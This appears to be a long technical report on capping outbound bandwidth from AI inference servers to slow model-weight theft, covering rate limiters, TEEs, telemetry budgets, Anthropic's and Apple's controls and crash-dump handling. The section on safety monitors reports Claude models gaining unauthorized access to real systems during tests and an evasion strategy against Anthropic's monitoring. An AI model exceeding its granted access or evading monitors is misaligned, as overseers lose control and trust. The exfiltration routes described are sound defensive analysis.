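RAND's example limit for a 3 TB model is about 410 MB a day. A burst size of 50 MB leaves 360 MB a day for refilling the bucket, or about 4.2 kB a second. If the link runs at 1.25 MB a second, the 100 agent reports from the earlier example (240 kB in total) leave in a fifth of a second instead of 50 seconds. A thief could empty a full bucket in 40 seconds, but refilling it would take 3 hours and 20 minutes.

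A simpler limiter that resets its count at midnight is less safe, because a thief could send 410 MB just before midnight and another 410 MB just after, for a total of 820 MB in 11 minutes.

Restarting a limiter can also weaken the cap if its bucket starts full. AWS uses a similar credit system for many of its smaller virtual machines, with separate buckets for incoming and outgoing traffic. Each machine starts with full credits, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance network bandwidth*. This suits ordinary customers, but if an attacker could restart the limiter in the example every ten minutes, the refilled bucket would let out more than 7 GB a day. A limiter that protects weights should start with an empty bucket.

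### Bursts across a fleet

Suppose each host may send 80 kB a second plus a burst of 3 GB. One host's burst could carry only a thousandth of a 3 TB model, but 1,000 compromised hosts with unused burst allowances, each sending one gigabit a second, could together send the whole model in 24 seconds. Without the burst allowance, they would need more than ten hours.

Commercial burst allowances are far larger. AWS lets its smaller machines burst for five minutes to an hour, and machines with fewer than 32 virtual processors can send up to 5 gigabits a second to the internet. At that speed, 16 of them could send 3 TB in five minutes.

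The provider can solve this by adding a bucket at the boundary that all the hosts share. A packet then needs permits from both its host's bucket and the shared one. If the shared bucket holds 30 GB, the fleet can't send more than 1 percent of the model in a burst, however many hosts the attacker controls. Because the hosts are rarely all busy at once, the shared bucket can be much smaller than the individual buckets combined without delaying many answers.

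### Counting bytes on a split fiber

An attacker who has taken over the limiter can make it report that everything is normal. To check its reports, the provider can put an optical splitter on the outgoing fiber, after the limiter. The splitter is a piece of glass that diverts part of the light to a separate counter. It has no software and needs no power. The counter only has to receive light and add up packet lengths, so an attacker has very little to exploit.

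If the limiter reports 400 MB for the day and the counter records 900 MB, the provider knows that one of them is wrong and can cut the link. However, both have to count the same way. Ethernet puts 20 bytes of signaling and empty space around each packet, adding 31 percent to a 64-byte packet. If only the counter included those bytes, it would raise false alarms.

A running total is also better than occasional speed measurements because it includes the bytes from even very short spikes. AWS's monitoring service reports traffic every one or five minutes, and AWS warns that it can miss such spikes.

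The alarm should go off if the counts don't match, if the bucket stays empty for an unusually long time, or if the counter stops reporting. It needs its own connection to the security team, because a thief could delay alarms sent over the capped link by filling that link with traffic.

### Failing closed and raising the limit

A limiter fails closed if traffic stops when the limiter breaks. Some network appliances instead connect their two ports directly when they lose power, which keeps the service running but could let an attacker remove the cap by crashing the appliance. BlueField blocks the host's traffic until its virtual switch has loaded, but then allows it by default, so the provider has to make sure the cap is active before the switch lets anything through. A limiter that fails closed interrupts the service when it breaks, so a provider that can't accept outages needs a spare with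 its own cap.

Who can raise the cap matters as much as the hardware that enforces it. AWS (2025) removed the time limit on bursts for the larger machines in two of its product lines, which doubled the bandwidth they could use continuously. A customer who had relied on the old limit to protect weights would have lost half of that protection because of AWS's decision. AWS says its operators can maintain servers only through authorized, logged commands, which helps trace a change but doesn't let the customer block it.

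A provider could require two people on different teams to approve any increase in the cap, delay every increase by a day, and make temporary increases expire automatically. For emergencies, it could approve a small increase in advance, such as the 11 percent that the remaining data centers need when one of ten fails. A slow link behind the adjustable limiter sets an upper bound. With the 10-megabit link, someone who turned the limiter off would still need four weeks to send a 3 TB model.

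### Confidential computing

Confidential computing protects the weights in a different way, by trying to keep them unreadable to the host. It runs the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of memory that the hardware closes off even from the operating system's kernel. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), written by an AI security company with the developer of Claude, assumes that the attacker controls everything outside the TEE. In its reference design, the weights reach the model in four steps:

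1. The host copies the encrypted weights into the TEE.
2. The TEE sends a key service a signed document that shows which code it is running.
3. The key service checks the document and returns the decryption key in a form that only this TEE can read.
4. The TEE decrypts the weights, runs the model and passes answers to the host through a single permitted channel.

The protection has to extend to the GPUs. Some, such as NVIDIA's H100, can decrypt data in their own protected memory. With other GPUs, the weights may travel unencrypted from the processor to the GPU, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic call "not airtight". Both organizations leave the links between GPUs out of scope, although a 3 TB model has to be spread over many GPUs.

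An output cap and a TEE fail in different circumstances:

| What goes wrong | What the cap still does | What the TEE still does |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker takes over the host's operating system | Limits the speed of theft | Keeps the weights unreadable |
| A flaw in the TEE exposes the weights | Limits the speed of theft | Nothing |
| Someone slips malicious code into the program inside the TEE | Limits the speed of theft | Nothing |
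| The limiter fails or someone raises the cap | Nothing | Keeps the weights unreadable |
| An attacker wants one customer's prompt | Almost nothing, because the prompt is small | Keeps it unreadable, if the customer encrypts it for the TEE |
| An attacker steals encrypted weights from storage outside the boundary and gets the key | Nothing | Nothing |

The last case requires only one compromised account. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attacker who takes over a company's AWS administrator account, finds the encrypted weights in cloud storage and edits the key service's policy to allow decryption. The weights never pass through an inference host, so neither the cap nor the TEE prevents the theft. For its two highest security levels, RAND proposes creating and storing the key inside the TEE. The provider can also keep the encrypted copies inside the boundary, which would help against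 thieves who store them now in the hope of decrypting them years later.

The cap is most useful against flaws in the TEE's own program. That program reads prompts from strangers, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a bug in how it handles them could let an attacker run code inside the TEE or read protected memory. It also includes large libraries such as PyTorch, which may contain flaws. The TEE must be able to send answers, so malicious code inside it could send weights through the same channel. A byte limit works even if the output is encrypted, because the limiter doesn't need to read the contents.

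Combining the two defenses adds less protection if both depend on the same supplier. On AWS, the Nitro Controller supplies the hypervisor that isolates a TEE and also manages the cards that carry network traffic. An attacker who could sign false Nitro software might defeat both defenses at once. A provider that owns its data center can avoid this by enforcing the cap in another manufacturer's equipment, but a cloud customer would need AWS to install such equipment outside the server.

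## Administration, logs and metrics: Anthropic's fleet and Apple's Private Cloud Compute

An output cap covers more than the model's answers. Inference servers also report their temperature and workload, keep logs of requests and let engineers connect to repair them. If a provider manages the servers like ordinary web servers, the logs and measurements, known as telemetry, can use many times more of the cap than the answers do.

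Anthropic and Apple have both restricted what leaves their AI servers besides answers. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave in order to protect its model weights, while Apple protects its users' data by limiting what kinds of records its servers can send at all.

### Anthropic's egress limits

In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it had begun to limit outgoing bandwidth from the computing environments that hold its model weights. The limit was one of more than 100 new security controls introduced with its model Claude Opus 4 under a tier of protection called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Many of the others followed established practice at other companies, but Anthropic's accompanying report, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), described the bandwidth limit as more unusual and experimental.

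Anthropic called the limits "preliminary" and expected to lower them until even a thief who had broken into much of its network would find it very difficult to copy a model before anyone noticed. The May 2025 limits were presumably too high to achieve this. Anthropic's security systems can also block traffic when they detect unusual bandwidth use, so the control works partly by detecting possible theft.

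Anthropic says that introducing the limits forced it to understand how data was leaving its internal systems, which helped it detect and respond to attacks. It doesn't list the data flows it found. The claim is plausible, because a low limit will soon interrupt any backup job or log stream that engineers didn't know about when they set it. Anthropic also thinks it may eventually have to move its weights to networks with no outside connection, and regards the limits as a step toward that.

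Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists the limits among ten notable controls and says they make weight theft slower and easier to detect. Several of the other controls restrict administrators. Users of privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour, and sensitive systems reject commands from outside approved networks, even if the sender has a valid password. Anthropic also collects security logs centrally and searches them automatically for suspicious patterns. Where appropriate, it runs tests to confirm that machines that shouldn't exchange traffic can't.

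ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of the next report, lists the same ten controls. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which six, so outsiders can't tell whether the bandwidth limits are affected.

Anthropic doesn't disclose the limits themselves in any of these accounts. It also doesn't say which device enforces them, whether logs and administrators' sessions count toward them, or how many exceptions it allows. Without knowing the limits, nobody outside the company can calculate a minimum transfer time.

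It is even less clear whether egress is limited on the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, through which Anthropic also offers Claude. Anthropic's 2025 report lists controls that such partners must have, including audit logs and code review by several people, but it doesn't list egress limits. The list isn't exhaustive, so the partners may have limits anyway. If one doesn't, a thief could avoid Anthropic's own limits by attacking that partner's copy of Claude.

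Anthropic says it designed its ASL-3 protections against criminals, activists and corporate spies. It excludes state attackers with new zero-day attacks and insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process weights. The draft SL5 standard is meant for those attackers.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) handles requests from iPhones, iPads and Macs that need a larger model than the device can run. In its 2024 announcement, *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple set the goal that nobody but the user, not even Apple's staff, should have access to the data in a request.

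Ordinary administration conflicts with that goal. During an outage, administrators can usually log in through a remote shell, a program for typing commands on a distant machine. Apple gives the example of an administrator who accidentally copies users' private data while backing up a live server. Criminals also try to steal administrators' credentials to get the same access.

Apple therefore left out the remote shell and interactive debugging tools. Nobody can add them to a running server, because it accepts only code that Apple has signed and approved for that machine.

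PCC also has no general-purpose logging. In most software, a programmer can write any text to a log, including the full text of a request that failed. PCC servers can send only structured logs and metrics that Apple has specified and audited in advance. SecurityWeek reports that Apple has released the source code of splunkloggingd, a program that filters the logs to prevent accidental disclosure.

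Outsiders can inspect the software that enforces these rules:

1. Apple records a cryptographic fingerprint of every release in a public log, from which it can't remove entries without detection.
2. Before sending a request, a user's device checks that the server is running software whose fingerprint is in the log. It encrypts the request so that only servers that pass this check can read it.
3. Apple publishes the software within 90 days of adding its fingerprint to the log, so that researchers can compare the two.

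Researchers can thus look for a hidden remote shell or a new log field, although a release may run for up to 90 days before they see it. Apple also gives them a program that simulates a PCC server on a Mac. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, outside auditors and selected researchers had access to the program before the public did.

These measures don't limit how many bytes a server can send, and Apple's announcement doesn't mention an output cap. An attacker who found a flaw in the inference software could still try to send model weights in place of answers. But Apple's design shows that a large service can run without a remote shell or free-text logs, two of the widest routes for data to leave a server.

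In 2026, Apple extended PCC beyond its own data centers to Google Cloud servers with NVIDIA GPUs. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that PCC's core requirements, including the ban on privileged access, remain the same. Apple says the ban also covers the software underneath its virtual machines, a layer that Google's staff would normally administer. Apple planned to phase in the full protections during a summer preview and update its security guide later in the year. The announcement doesn't describe the logs that leave the Google servers.

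| | Anthropic's ASL-3 systems | Apple's PCC |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Prevent theft of weights | Keep users' data private |
| Limit on outgoing bytes | Yes, but the values are secret | None described |
| Administrators' access | Temporary access to weights, with a second person's approval | No remote shell or interactive debugging |
| Logs | Central security logs; volume not disclosed | Only pre-specified, structured records |
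| Outside inspection | Audits and hired penetration testers | Published software, with tools for researchers |

### A telemetry budget for one server

Neither company gives its telemetry volume in these accounts, but a rough estimate is possible for the illustrative server, which sends out 20,000 tokens a second. If an average answer has 500 tokens, the server completes 40 answers a second. If an average prompt has 4,500 tokens, output makes up 10 percent of all tokens, the upper end of the earlier estimate for commercial services.

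The server could produce five kinds of records:

- Metrics are regular readings, such as the temperature of each GPU or the number of waiting requests.
- A request log has one entry per request, showing who sent it, when it arrived and whether it succeeded.
- A trace records how long each step of a request took, so that engineers can find the cause of a delay.
- A full text log contains every prompt and answer.
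- Captured activations are the internal numbers, computed for each token, that interpretability researchers study.

In a model with a width of 16,384, the activations of one layer take 16,384 × 2 = 32,768 bytes per token, compared with 4 bytes for the token's text. The other sizes in the table are assumptions. The last column shows how long a thief would need to send out a 3 TB model if the provider raised the cap to fit the answers plus that one kind of record.

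| Item | Arithmetic | Bytes per second | Compared with answers | Minimum transfer time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers alone | 20,000 tokens × 4 bytes | 80 kB | 1 | 14 months |
| Metrics | 1,000 readings × 200 bytes, every 15 seconds | 13 kB | 0.17 | 12 months |
| Request log | 40 entries × 1 kB | 40 kB | 0.5 | 9.5 months |
| Traces | 40 requests × 20 steps × 500 bytes | 400 kB | 5 | 10 weeks |
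| Full text log | 40 requests × 5,000 tokens × 4 bytes | 800 kB | 10 | 39 days |
| Activations, one layer | 20,000 tokens × 32,768 bytes | 655 MB | 8,200 | 76 minutes |

Traces, full text logs and activations each produce more data than the answers. The four kinds of records other than activations total 1.25 MB a second, about 16 times as much as the answers, and would reduce the minimum transfer time from 14 months to 26 days. Capturing activations from 100 layers would produce about 66 GB a second, more than a 400-gigabit link can carry.

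Metrics are a small share of a busy server's output but can be most of a quiet one's, because the server sends them whether or not anyone is using it. At 13 kB a second, they add up to 1.15 GB a day. RAND's example limit for a 3 TB model allows only about 410 MB a day for all output.

### Making the telemetry fit

In the data center described earlier, the intake and release servers can record prompts and answers outside the boundary, so the full text log doesn't have to cross it, and an attacker on the inference host can't change the record. The two servers can also log who sent each request and how long the answer was, so the host only has to supply details such as how long the request waited for a GPU. If these fit into a 16-byte record, the host's part of the request log shrinks from 40 kB to 640 bytes a second.

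A fixed schema, which lists the fields and their sizes, shrinks the metrics. The 200 bytes assumed for each reading are mostly names and labels. If the sender and receiver agree on the order of the readings, the server can send just a four-byte value for each, or 267 bytes a second. The schema must not include a free-text field, because a thief could write anything there. Error messages therefore have to become numbered codes, and an engineer may see only a code meaning "other" when an unanticipated error occurs.

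Aggregating metrics reduces the total data a fleet sends. If 1,000 servers each send 267 bytes a second, the total is 267 kB a second. A collector inside the boundary could instead combine each reading across the fleet once a minute and send only the average, the highest and lowest values, and the numbers of the two machines that reported those extremes. At 16 bytes per reading, the whole fleet would send 267 bytes a second. Engineers could still spot the hottest machine, but a second faulty machine might go unnoticed.

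Sampling works well for traces, which need only 128 bytes a second if the server exports one trace in 100 and uses 16 bytes for each step. The intake server should choose which requests to sample, because a compromised host could choose the ones that look harmless. Sampling doesn't reduce activations enough, because even one token in 10,000, from a single layer, would produce 66 kB a second, almost as much as the answers.

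As in an SL5 enclave, programs have to analyze activations inside and send out only the results. Sending one byte per answer, such as a score for how likely the model was to have been deceptive, takes 40 bytes a second. Traces and text also take up little enough space to keep inside. Thirty days of complete traces would need about 1 TB per server, and 30 days of prompts and answers about 2 TB. Activations from one layer would fill 57 TB a day, so the provider could keep only a small selection.

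| Item | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metrics | 13 kB/s | 267 B/s | Four-byte values in a fixed order |
| Request log | 40 kB/s | 640 B/s | Outside machines record the rest |
| Traces | 400 kB/s | 128 B/s | One in 100, in a compact format |
| Full text log | 800 kB/s | 0 | Outside machines record it |
| Activations | 655 MB/s | 40 B/s | Analysis inside, one score per answer |
| Total | 657 MB/s | 1.1 kB/s | |

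The reduced telemetry adds just over 1 percent to the volume of the answers, and the minimum transfer time stays at about 14 months. It would use 93 MB of RAND's 410 MB a day, or nearly a quarter, which is manageable but not negligible.

A thief can still hide stolen data in permitted fields, since a false temperature looks much like a real one. If each flow has its own cap, sending out 3 TB would take 88 years through one server's telemetry but only 32 days through that of 1,000 servers. This is another reason to combine the readings before they leave.

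Separate caps also help when something breaks. A faulty server may produce thousands of error messages a second, which can delay customers' answers if both share one cap. With separate caps, the error messages queue inside while the answers continue. The provider can also set a sensitive alarm on the telemetry link, because traffic there should hardly vary. The provider still needs an overall cap, so that any new flow has to take bytes from the existing ones.

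### Administrators and temporary exceptions

A remote shell needs very little bandwidth for ordinary work. A full screen of text is about 2 kB, so an administrator who reads 100 screens in an hour receives 200 kB. However, the same shell can copy a file of any size. If it runs over a separate management network without a bandwidth cap, anyone who steals an administrator's password can use it to copy files out, bypassing the limit on answers.

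A shell limited to 1 kB a second would still be usable for reading text, but it would also still give an intruder control of the machine. A provider could follow Apple and replace the shell with a short list of commands, such as restarting a program or installing a signed update. Each command could return a numbered result of a few bytes. These commands would cover routine maintenance, but for a fault that requires exploring the machine, an engineer would have to work inside the building.

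Engineers will sometimes need to export more data than the telemetry cap allows. Two-person approval and automatic expiry, the safeguards suggested earlier for raising the cap, would also suit these exceptions. Anthropic already uses both for access to weights, and requires employees to log in with a physical security key and explain why they need access.

An exception to an output cap should be limited in bytes as well as time. If two people approve one hour at 10 MB a second to retrieve a 2 GB file, a thief could use the remaining time to send out another 34 GB. A 2 GB limit would prevent that. The second approver should also be able to examine the file, which is especially hard with memory dumps and performance recordings.

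Exceptions also add up. Allowing 10 MB a second for one hour a week would be enough to copy out a 3 TB model in about 19 months, even if every request seemed reasonable. Under RAND's example limit of 150 GB a year, four such hours would use up nearly the whole allowance. The provider therefore needs a yearly limit on all exceptions combined, as well as a limit on each one.

Anthropic's 2025 report lists "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among the company's next steps, but doesn't specify how many of these involved bandwidth. Some exceptions are normal in a large company, but a low official bandwidth limit provides little protection if important systems are exempt from it.

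### Safety monitors and complete records

Safety reviewers have good reason to want a model's reasoning as well as its answers, rather than just a few numbers, because the reasoning may reveal an intention that isn't apparent from the answer. In the earlier agent task, sending the reasoning to reviewers outside the boundary would multiply the output by 14.

Anthropic's April 2026 risk update suggests how much a company might want to check. One automated monitor reads completions that include reasoning. It covers most employees and reads every such completion from the most common agent programs. A second monitor also reads the prompts, but only for 25 percent of exchanges in which those programs take an action and 0.2 percent of other internal API traffic that shows signs of tool use. Researchers then review about 50 agent runs a week by hand.

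Anthropic doesn't say whether the monitors run inside the environments covered by its egress limits. If they ran outside and read a quarter of the reasoning from tasks like the one above, the output would more than quadruple. If they ran inside, only the cases for human review would have to leave. Even at 500,000 tokens each, the 50 runs would total 100 MB a week, or 3.5 percent of RAND's example allowance.

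This arrangement depends on the monitors selecting the right cases. A staff member of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found a strategy it almost never detected. In real use, Claude Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs by mistake. A monitor flagged both incidents, but they didn't reach the researchers, probably because the next filter focused on more dangerous kinds of behavior.

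Some questions also arise only months later. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. The earliest, in April 2026, went unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter from US Rep. Casar's office. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

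From May 2025 to April 2026, according to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons misuse did not run on traffic from human feedback contractors. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the log of suspicious requests. Anthropic had kept transcripts, so it could still review the traffic afterward, and it found no evidence of concerning misuse. In another incident, an agent outside the monitoring system deleted many jobs. Anthropic believes this was a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm it.

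These incidents are a strong reason to keep complete records, but the records can stay inside the boundary. Reviewers could search them from a room in the same building and take out only their findings. Outside experts would need permission to enter, and a provider could use the security rules as an excuse to keep critics away. A fair arrangement would guarantee outside experts access and let them choose which records to read.

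An attacker inside the boundary can also more easily alter records kept there. Anthropic keeps all transcripts from reinforcement learning and most from evaluations, but notes that they support later investigations only if nobody has tampered with them. To make later changes detectable, the provider could compute one 32-byte fingerprint of all new records every minute and send it to a separate machine outside the boundary. This would use less than one byte a second of bandwidth. The fingerprints would not reveal a record that was already false when the host wrote it.

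Apple's approach makes such reviews impossible, because PCC deletes a user's data as soon as it returns the response. By contrast, ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic intends to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days, because some attacks become visible only across many requests. Storing the data inside the boundary prevents it from using up the output cap, but doesn't satisfy customers who want the provider to keep no data.

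### Slower repairs

Sparse telemetry makes rare faults harder to find. Suppose one request in 100,000 fails for an unknown reason. The illustrative server would have about 35 such failures a day, but an engineer who receives one trace in 100 would see one about every three days. If the server stores all its traces internally, a search program on it can find all 35 and send out a short summary of what they have in common. But the engineer has to know what to search for, and each new kind of search needs a tested program.

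On a busy server, it is reasonable to give engineers more data. Allowing ten times the reduced telemetry, or about 11 kB a second, would cut the minimum transfer time for a 3 TB model only from 14 months to between 12 and 13, and faster repairs may well justify that. Going back to full traces and text logs would cut it by more than a year.

A service under RAND's example limit has much less room for telemetry. Ten times the reduced telemetry would be 930 MB a day, more than twice the entire allowance. The service's engineers would have to diagnose most faults inside the boundary, and its users would have to accept longer outages.

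## Crash dumps and memory snapshots: Microsoft's Storm-0558 investigation

When sparse telemetry can't explain a fault, engineers often turn to a crash dump, a file that records a program's memory at the moment it failed. A dump of an inference host may contain the model's weights. If someone copies the file to an ordinary office network for analysis, the weights leave the restricted server during a routine repair, with no attacker involved.

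Microsoft once believed that a secret had left one of its isolated networks in a crash dump. It later said it had found no dump containing the secret, and nobody has established how the secret got out.

### A stolen signing key

In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 broke into the email of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board, a US panel of government and industry experts, reports that the group is believed to have ties to China.

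The hackers had a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. Microsoft's login system used such keys to sign digital passes that prove to a mail server who is logged in, so the hackers could make their own passes. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software made it work for business and government accounts too.

Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about how the group got the key, including theft by an insider and the use of a quantum computer that could break encryption.

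### The crash-dump explanation and its correction

On September 6, 2023, Microsoft published what it considered the most probable explanation. According to Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023), the theft happened in four steps:

1. In April 2021, the system that signed consumer logins crashed and saved a dump of the failed process.
2. Microsoft's software should have removed secrets from the dump, but a timing error left the key in it.
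3. Staff moved the dump from the isolated production network to a debugging environment on the corporate network, which was connected to the internet. Microsoft's scanners failed to spot the key.
4. Storm-0558 took over the corporate account of an engineer who had access to the debugging environment, and copied the dump.

Microsoft had no record of the last step because it had not kept its logs long enough. In November 2023, Microsoft told the board that it had found no evidence of a dump containing the key, and that it had realized its mistake soon after publishing its explanation. It did not correct the public account until March 12, 2024.

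Microsoft had also described moving the dump as standard practice, but in the correction it said that its rules hadn't prohibited the move. It added that the timing error affected whether a dump could leave the signing environment, rather than whether the dump could contain the key.

The crash-dump route was never confirmed. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that Microsoft didn't know how or when Storm-0558 had obtained the key. Microsoft's leading hypothesis is still that operational errors let the key out and that the group found it in a debugging environment through an engineer's account. But Microsoft has no direct evidence linking the group's 2021 break-in to the 2023 attack.

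The correction shows that staff could have taken a dump out of an isolated network without breaking a rule. Microsoft now prohibits removing dumps from its production environment and has acknowledged limitations in its credential scanners.

### How weights differ from a key

A signing key is a few kilobytes at most, and a 3 TB model is 1.5 billion times larger than a 2 kB key. An output cap can't stop a file as small as a key, but a dump holding hundreds of gigabytes of weights would take months to cross a link limited to 80 kB a second. To move it faster, someone would have to raise the cap, use another link or carry out a drive. The main risk is that staff approve one of these steps because they see it as a normal part of fixing a server.

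Weights are also easier to detect than a key. A scanner has to find a key among billions of other bytes, but a file large enough to hold much of a model should trigger an alert by its size alone.

However, a small dump can be just as dangerous if an attacker already has an encrypted copy of the model and the dump contains the key.

### What each debugging file contains

Engineers use several kinds of files to diagnose faults, and their names don't make clear which ones contain weights.

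A core dump records the main memory of one program. During inference, the weights are normally in GPU memory, which is outside a program's ordinary address space, according to *GPU Checkpointing*, documentation for CRIU, a tool that saves and restores running Linux programs. A core dump therefore usually misses the weights, but it can include them if the program keeps a copy in main memory, for example while loading the model.

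An operating system writes a kernel dump when it crashes. Depending on the settings, the dump contains the system's own memory or all of main memory, which may include weight files recently read from disk.

A GPU core dump records the state of the GPU after a fault. It is off by default, but when enabled it includes all accessible memory unless configured otherwise, according to NVIDIA's *Coredump Attributes Control API*. For large models, the dump can reach hundreds of gigabytes, vLLM developer Kaichao You (2025) warns in *CUDA Core Dump*. When GPU core dumps are enabled, a GPU fault also produces a process core dump by default, so engineers have two files to protect.

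A GPU checkpoint saves a running program so that it can resume later. NVIDIA's *Checkpointing CUDA Applications with CRIU* describes a tool that pauses the GPU's work and copies the GPU's memory into main memory. CRIU can then write the whole program to disk. That file contains the model's weights, and an ordinary process dump made during the pause could contain them too.

A PyTorch memory snapshot lists the address and size of each block of memory and the code that requested it, according to PyTorch's *Understanding CUDA Memory Usage* (2023). It doesn't include the data stored in those blocks. Each event in the list takes several kilobytes, so a million events at 4 kB each would fill 4 GB.

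A profiler trace records which operations ran and how long they took. If each GPU runs 50,000 operations a second and each entry takes 300 bytes, eight GPUs produce about 7 GB a minute.

The table gives each file's maximum size for a server with eight 80 GB GPUs and an assumed 2 TB of main memory.

| File | Does it contain weights? | Possible size |
|---|---|---|
| Process core dump | Only if the program has a copy in main memory | Up to 2 TB |
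| Kernel dump | Possibly, if it covers all of main memory | Up to 2 TB |
| GPU core dump, default contents | Yes | Up to 640 GB |
| GPU core dump without memory contents | At most a few values left in the processors' registers | Up to a few hundred MB |
| GPU checkpoint | Yes, unless the software leaves them out | Up to 640 GB of GPU memory, plus the program's main memory |
| PyTorch memory snapshot | No, only descriptions of memory | Can reach several GB |
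| Profiler trace | No, only operations and times | About 7 GB a minute in the example |

Files without weights can still reveal secrets. If a snapshot shows a 4.2 GB block for the final layer of a model with a 128,000-token vocabulary and two-byte weights, dividing the block's size by the vocabulary size and then by two gives the model's width, 16,384. PyTorch's snapshot format also has a free-text field for a program's own notes, where a thief could put pieces of the weights.

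### How much of a model one dump can hold

A dump of a server with eight 80 GB GPUs can contain at most 640 GB of GPU memory, some of which holds KV caches and intermediate results. Llama 3.1 405B takes up only 405 GB at one byte per weight, so a single dump could contain the entire model.

A 3 TB model needs at least five such servers, so one dump could hold at most 21 percent of it. But a fault that crashes the whole group could produce five dumps at once, and together they could contain every weight.

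Sending a 640 GB dump takes 13 seconds over an uncapped link of 50 GB a second, but about three months at 80 kB a second. Under RAND's example limit for a 3 TB model, the dump would use up more than four years' allowance.

File size is a poor guide to how much of a model a file contains. *CRIUgpu* (2025) tested a way to save GPU programs. Its checkpoints of several models on one H100 ranged from about 5 to 60 GB, and GPU memory made up more than 80 percent of each. A checkpoint of GPT-2 Small took about 10 GB on one A100 and 41 GB on four, because each GPU held its own copy of the model. The model has 124 million weights, which take up about 0.5 GB at four bytes each. These were training runs, which keep much more in memory than inference does.

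Some checkpoints can leave the weights out. Services use checkpoints to restart a failed server without repeating its long setup, and a smaller file loads faster. *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (2026) estimates loading time as file size divided by transfer speed, so 640 GB would take 64 seconds at 10 GB a second. Its system saves the program before it accepts any requests, drops the empty KV cache and, in one design, removes the weights. The server still has to get the weights from elsewhere, but the checkpoint becomes much less dangerous to store.

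### Rules for handling dumps

The safest option is not to write dumps at all, so providers should leave both GPU and process dumps off by default. They lose little in normal operation by doing so. You advises against enabling GPU dumps in production anyway, because the extra error checks slow the GPU down, and recommends turning them on only once engineers can reliably reproduce a fault.

If engineers do need a dump, they should first try one without memory contents. NVIDIA's software has settings that leave out each kind of GPU memory, and another that logs the fault's details without writing a file. The log in one of You's examples gives the error type, the GPU, the processor and thread group involved, the instruction address and the function name. If both sides shared a numbered list of functions, these details would fit in 17 bytes, small enough for the fixed telemetry format suggested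 earlier.

A full dump should go to an encrypted drive in the server itself or elsewhere inside the boundary. NVIDIA's software normally saves the file in the program's current directory, which disappears if the program runs in a temporary container. A persistent directory avoids this loss, but if it is on shared storage outside the boundary, the dump leaves automatically, perhaps at hundreds of times the speed of the capped link.

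Engineers can then examine the dump on a separate machine inside the boundary. To avoid writing a file, they can instead have the GPU stop at the fault and wait for a debugger, with its memory intact. This takes the server out of service until someone has examined the GPU.

The provider should delete each dump automatically after a fixed time, such as a week, and limit how many a server can write. A server that crashed every ten minutes and saved 640 GB each time would produce 92 TB a day. But the record of who created, opened or copied each dump should last for years. As Microsoft's missing logs show, an investigator may need to know what happened to a file long after anyone has a reason to keep it.

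A second person should review any findings before they leave the boundary. Writing a new report is safer than removing secrets from the dump, because weights look like random numbers and a scanner can miss a key. The report might name the faulty function, the line of code and the type of error in less than a kilobyte.

These rules mainly prevent accidents, because an attacker who controls the host can turn dumps on again or read the weights directly from memory.

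### Faults that appear only at full scale

A small dump is often enough to locate a fault. You's *Tracing Hanging and Complicated GPU Kernels Down To The Source Code* describes a dump with no GPU memory contents that identified the exact line where a test program had stopped responding. It also reports that vLLM's developers used dumps to solve a real hang that was hard to reproduce. Getting this much detail from a small dump requires building the software with line information. vLLM's standard build leaves it out to save space, so a provider should add it before a fault occurs.

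Other faults depend on the data in memory. A small dump may show which function failed but not the bad value that caused the failure. Engineers would normally reproduce the fault on a test machine, but this is difficult if it appears only in a large fleet. Suppose a fault affects one answer in 100 million. A fleet of 1,000 of the illustrative servers, each completing 40 answers a second, would encounter it on average every 42 minutes. A single test server would go about 29 days between failures, and might never fail if the fault needs many machines working together.

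The test server also can't use the real weights if it is outside the boundary. Engineers could replace them with random numbers and keep the model's dimensions the same, which would reproduce some faults. One error that You describes occurred because vLLM's code assumed that two dimensions were equal, which wasn't true of the model GLM-4.5V, so the values of the weights didn't matter. But if a fault depends on particular weights or on what the model writes, engineers have to study it inside the boundary.

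Even unlimited access to dumps would leave some faults unexplained. According to You, hardware errors, failed memory access between GPUs, and failed requests for more memory don't trigger a GPU core dump. A PyTorch snapshot can help with the memory shortage, but engineers need different records for the other two. A GPU that produces wrong numbers without crashing may not create a dump either.

### Getting help from a vendor

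A provider sometimes needs the GPU maker's help to diagnose a fault. Finn notes in *Reverse-engineering NVIDIA's cuda-checkpoint for faster cold starts* that NVIDIA documents how to use its checkpoint tool but not how the tool works inside its closed-source driver. Both of You's articles thank NVIDIA employees for their help.

Vendors often need more information than the first report contains. In heibaidaolx123's NVIDIA forum post *How can I add symbols information when debugging a GPU core dump*, a developer asked for help with a dump of a hard-to-reproduce bug because the debugger froze when reading GPU memory. An NVIDIA employee asked for more details. If a provider can't share the dump, each further question may require another analysis inside the boundary and another review.

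Sending the vendor a full dump would put the weights on a network that the provider can't monitor. A confidentiality agreement would restrict what the vendor's staff may do with the file, but wouldn't stop someone from stealing it. The provider could instead send a small dump, or a test program that reproduces the fault with random weights.

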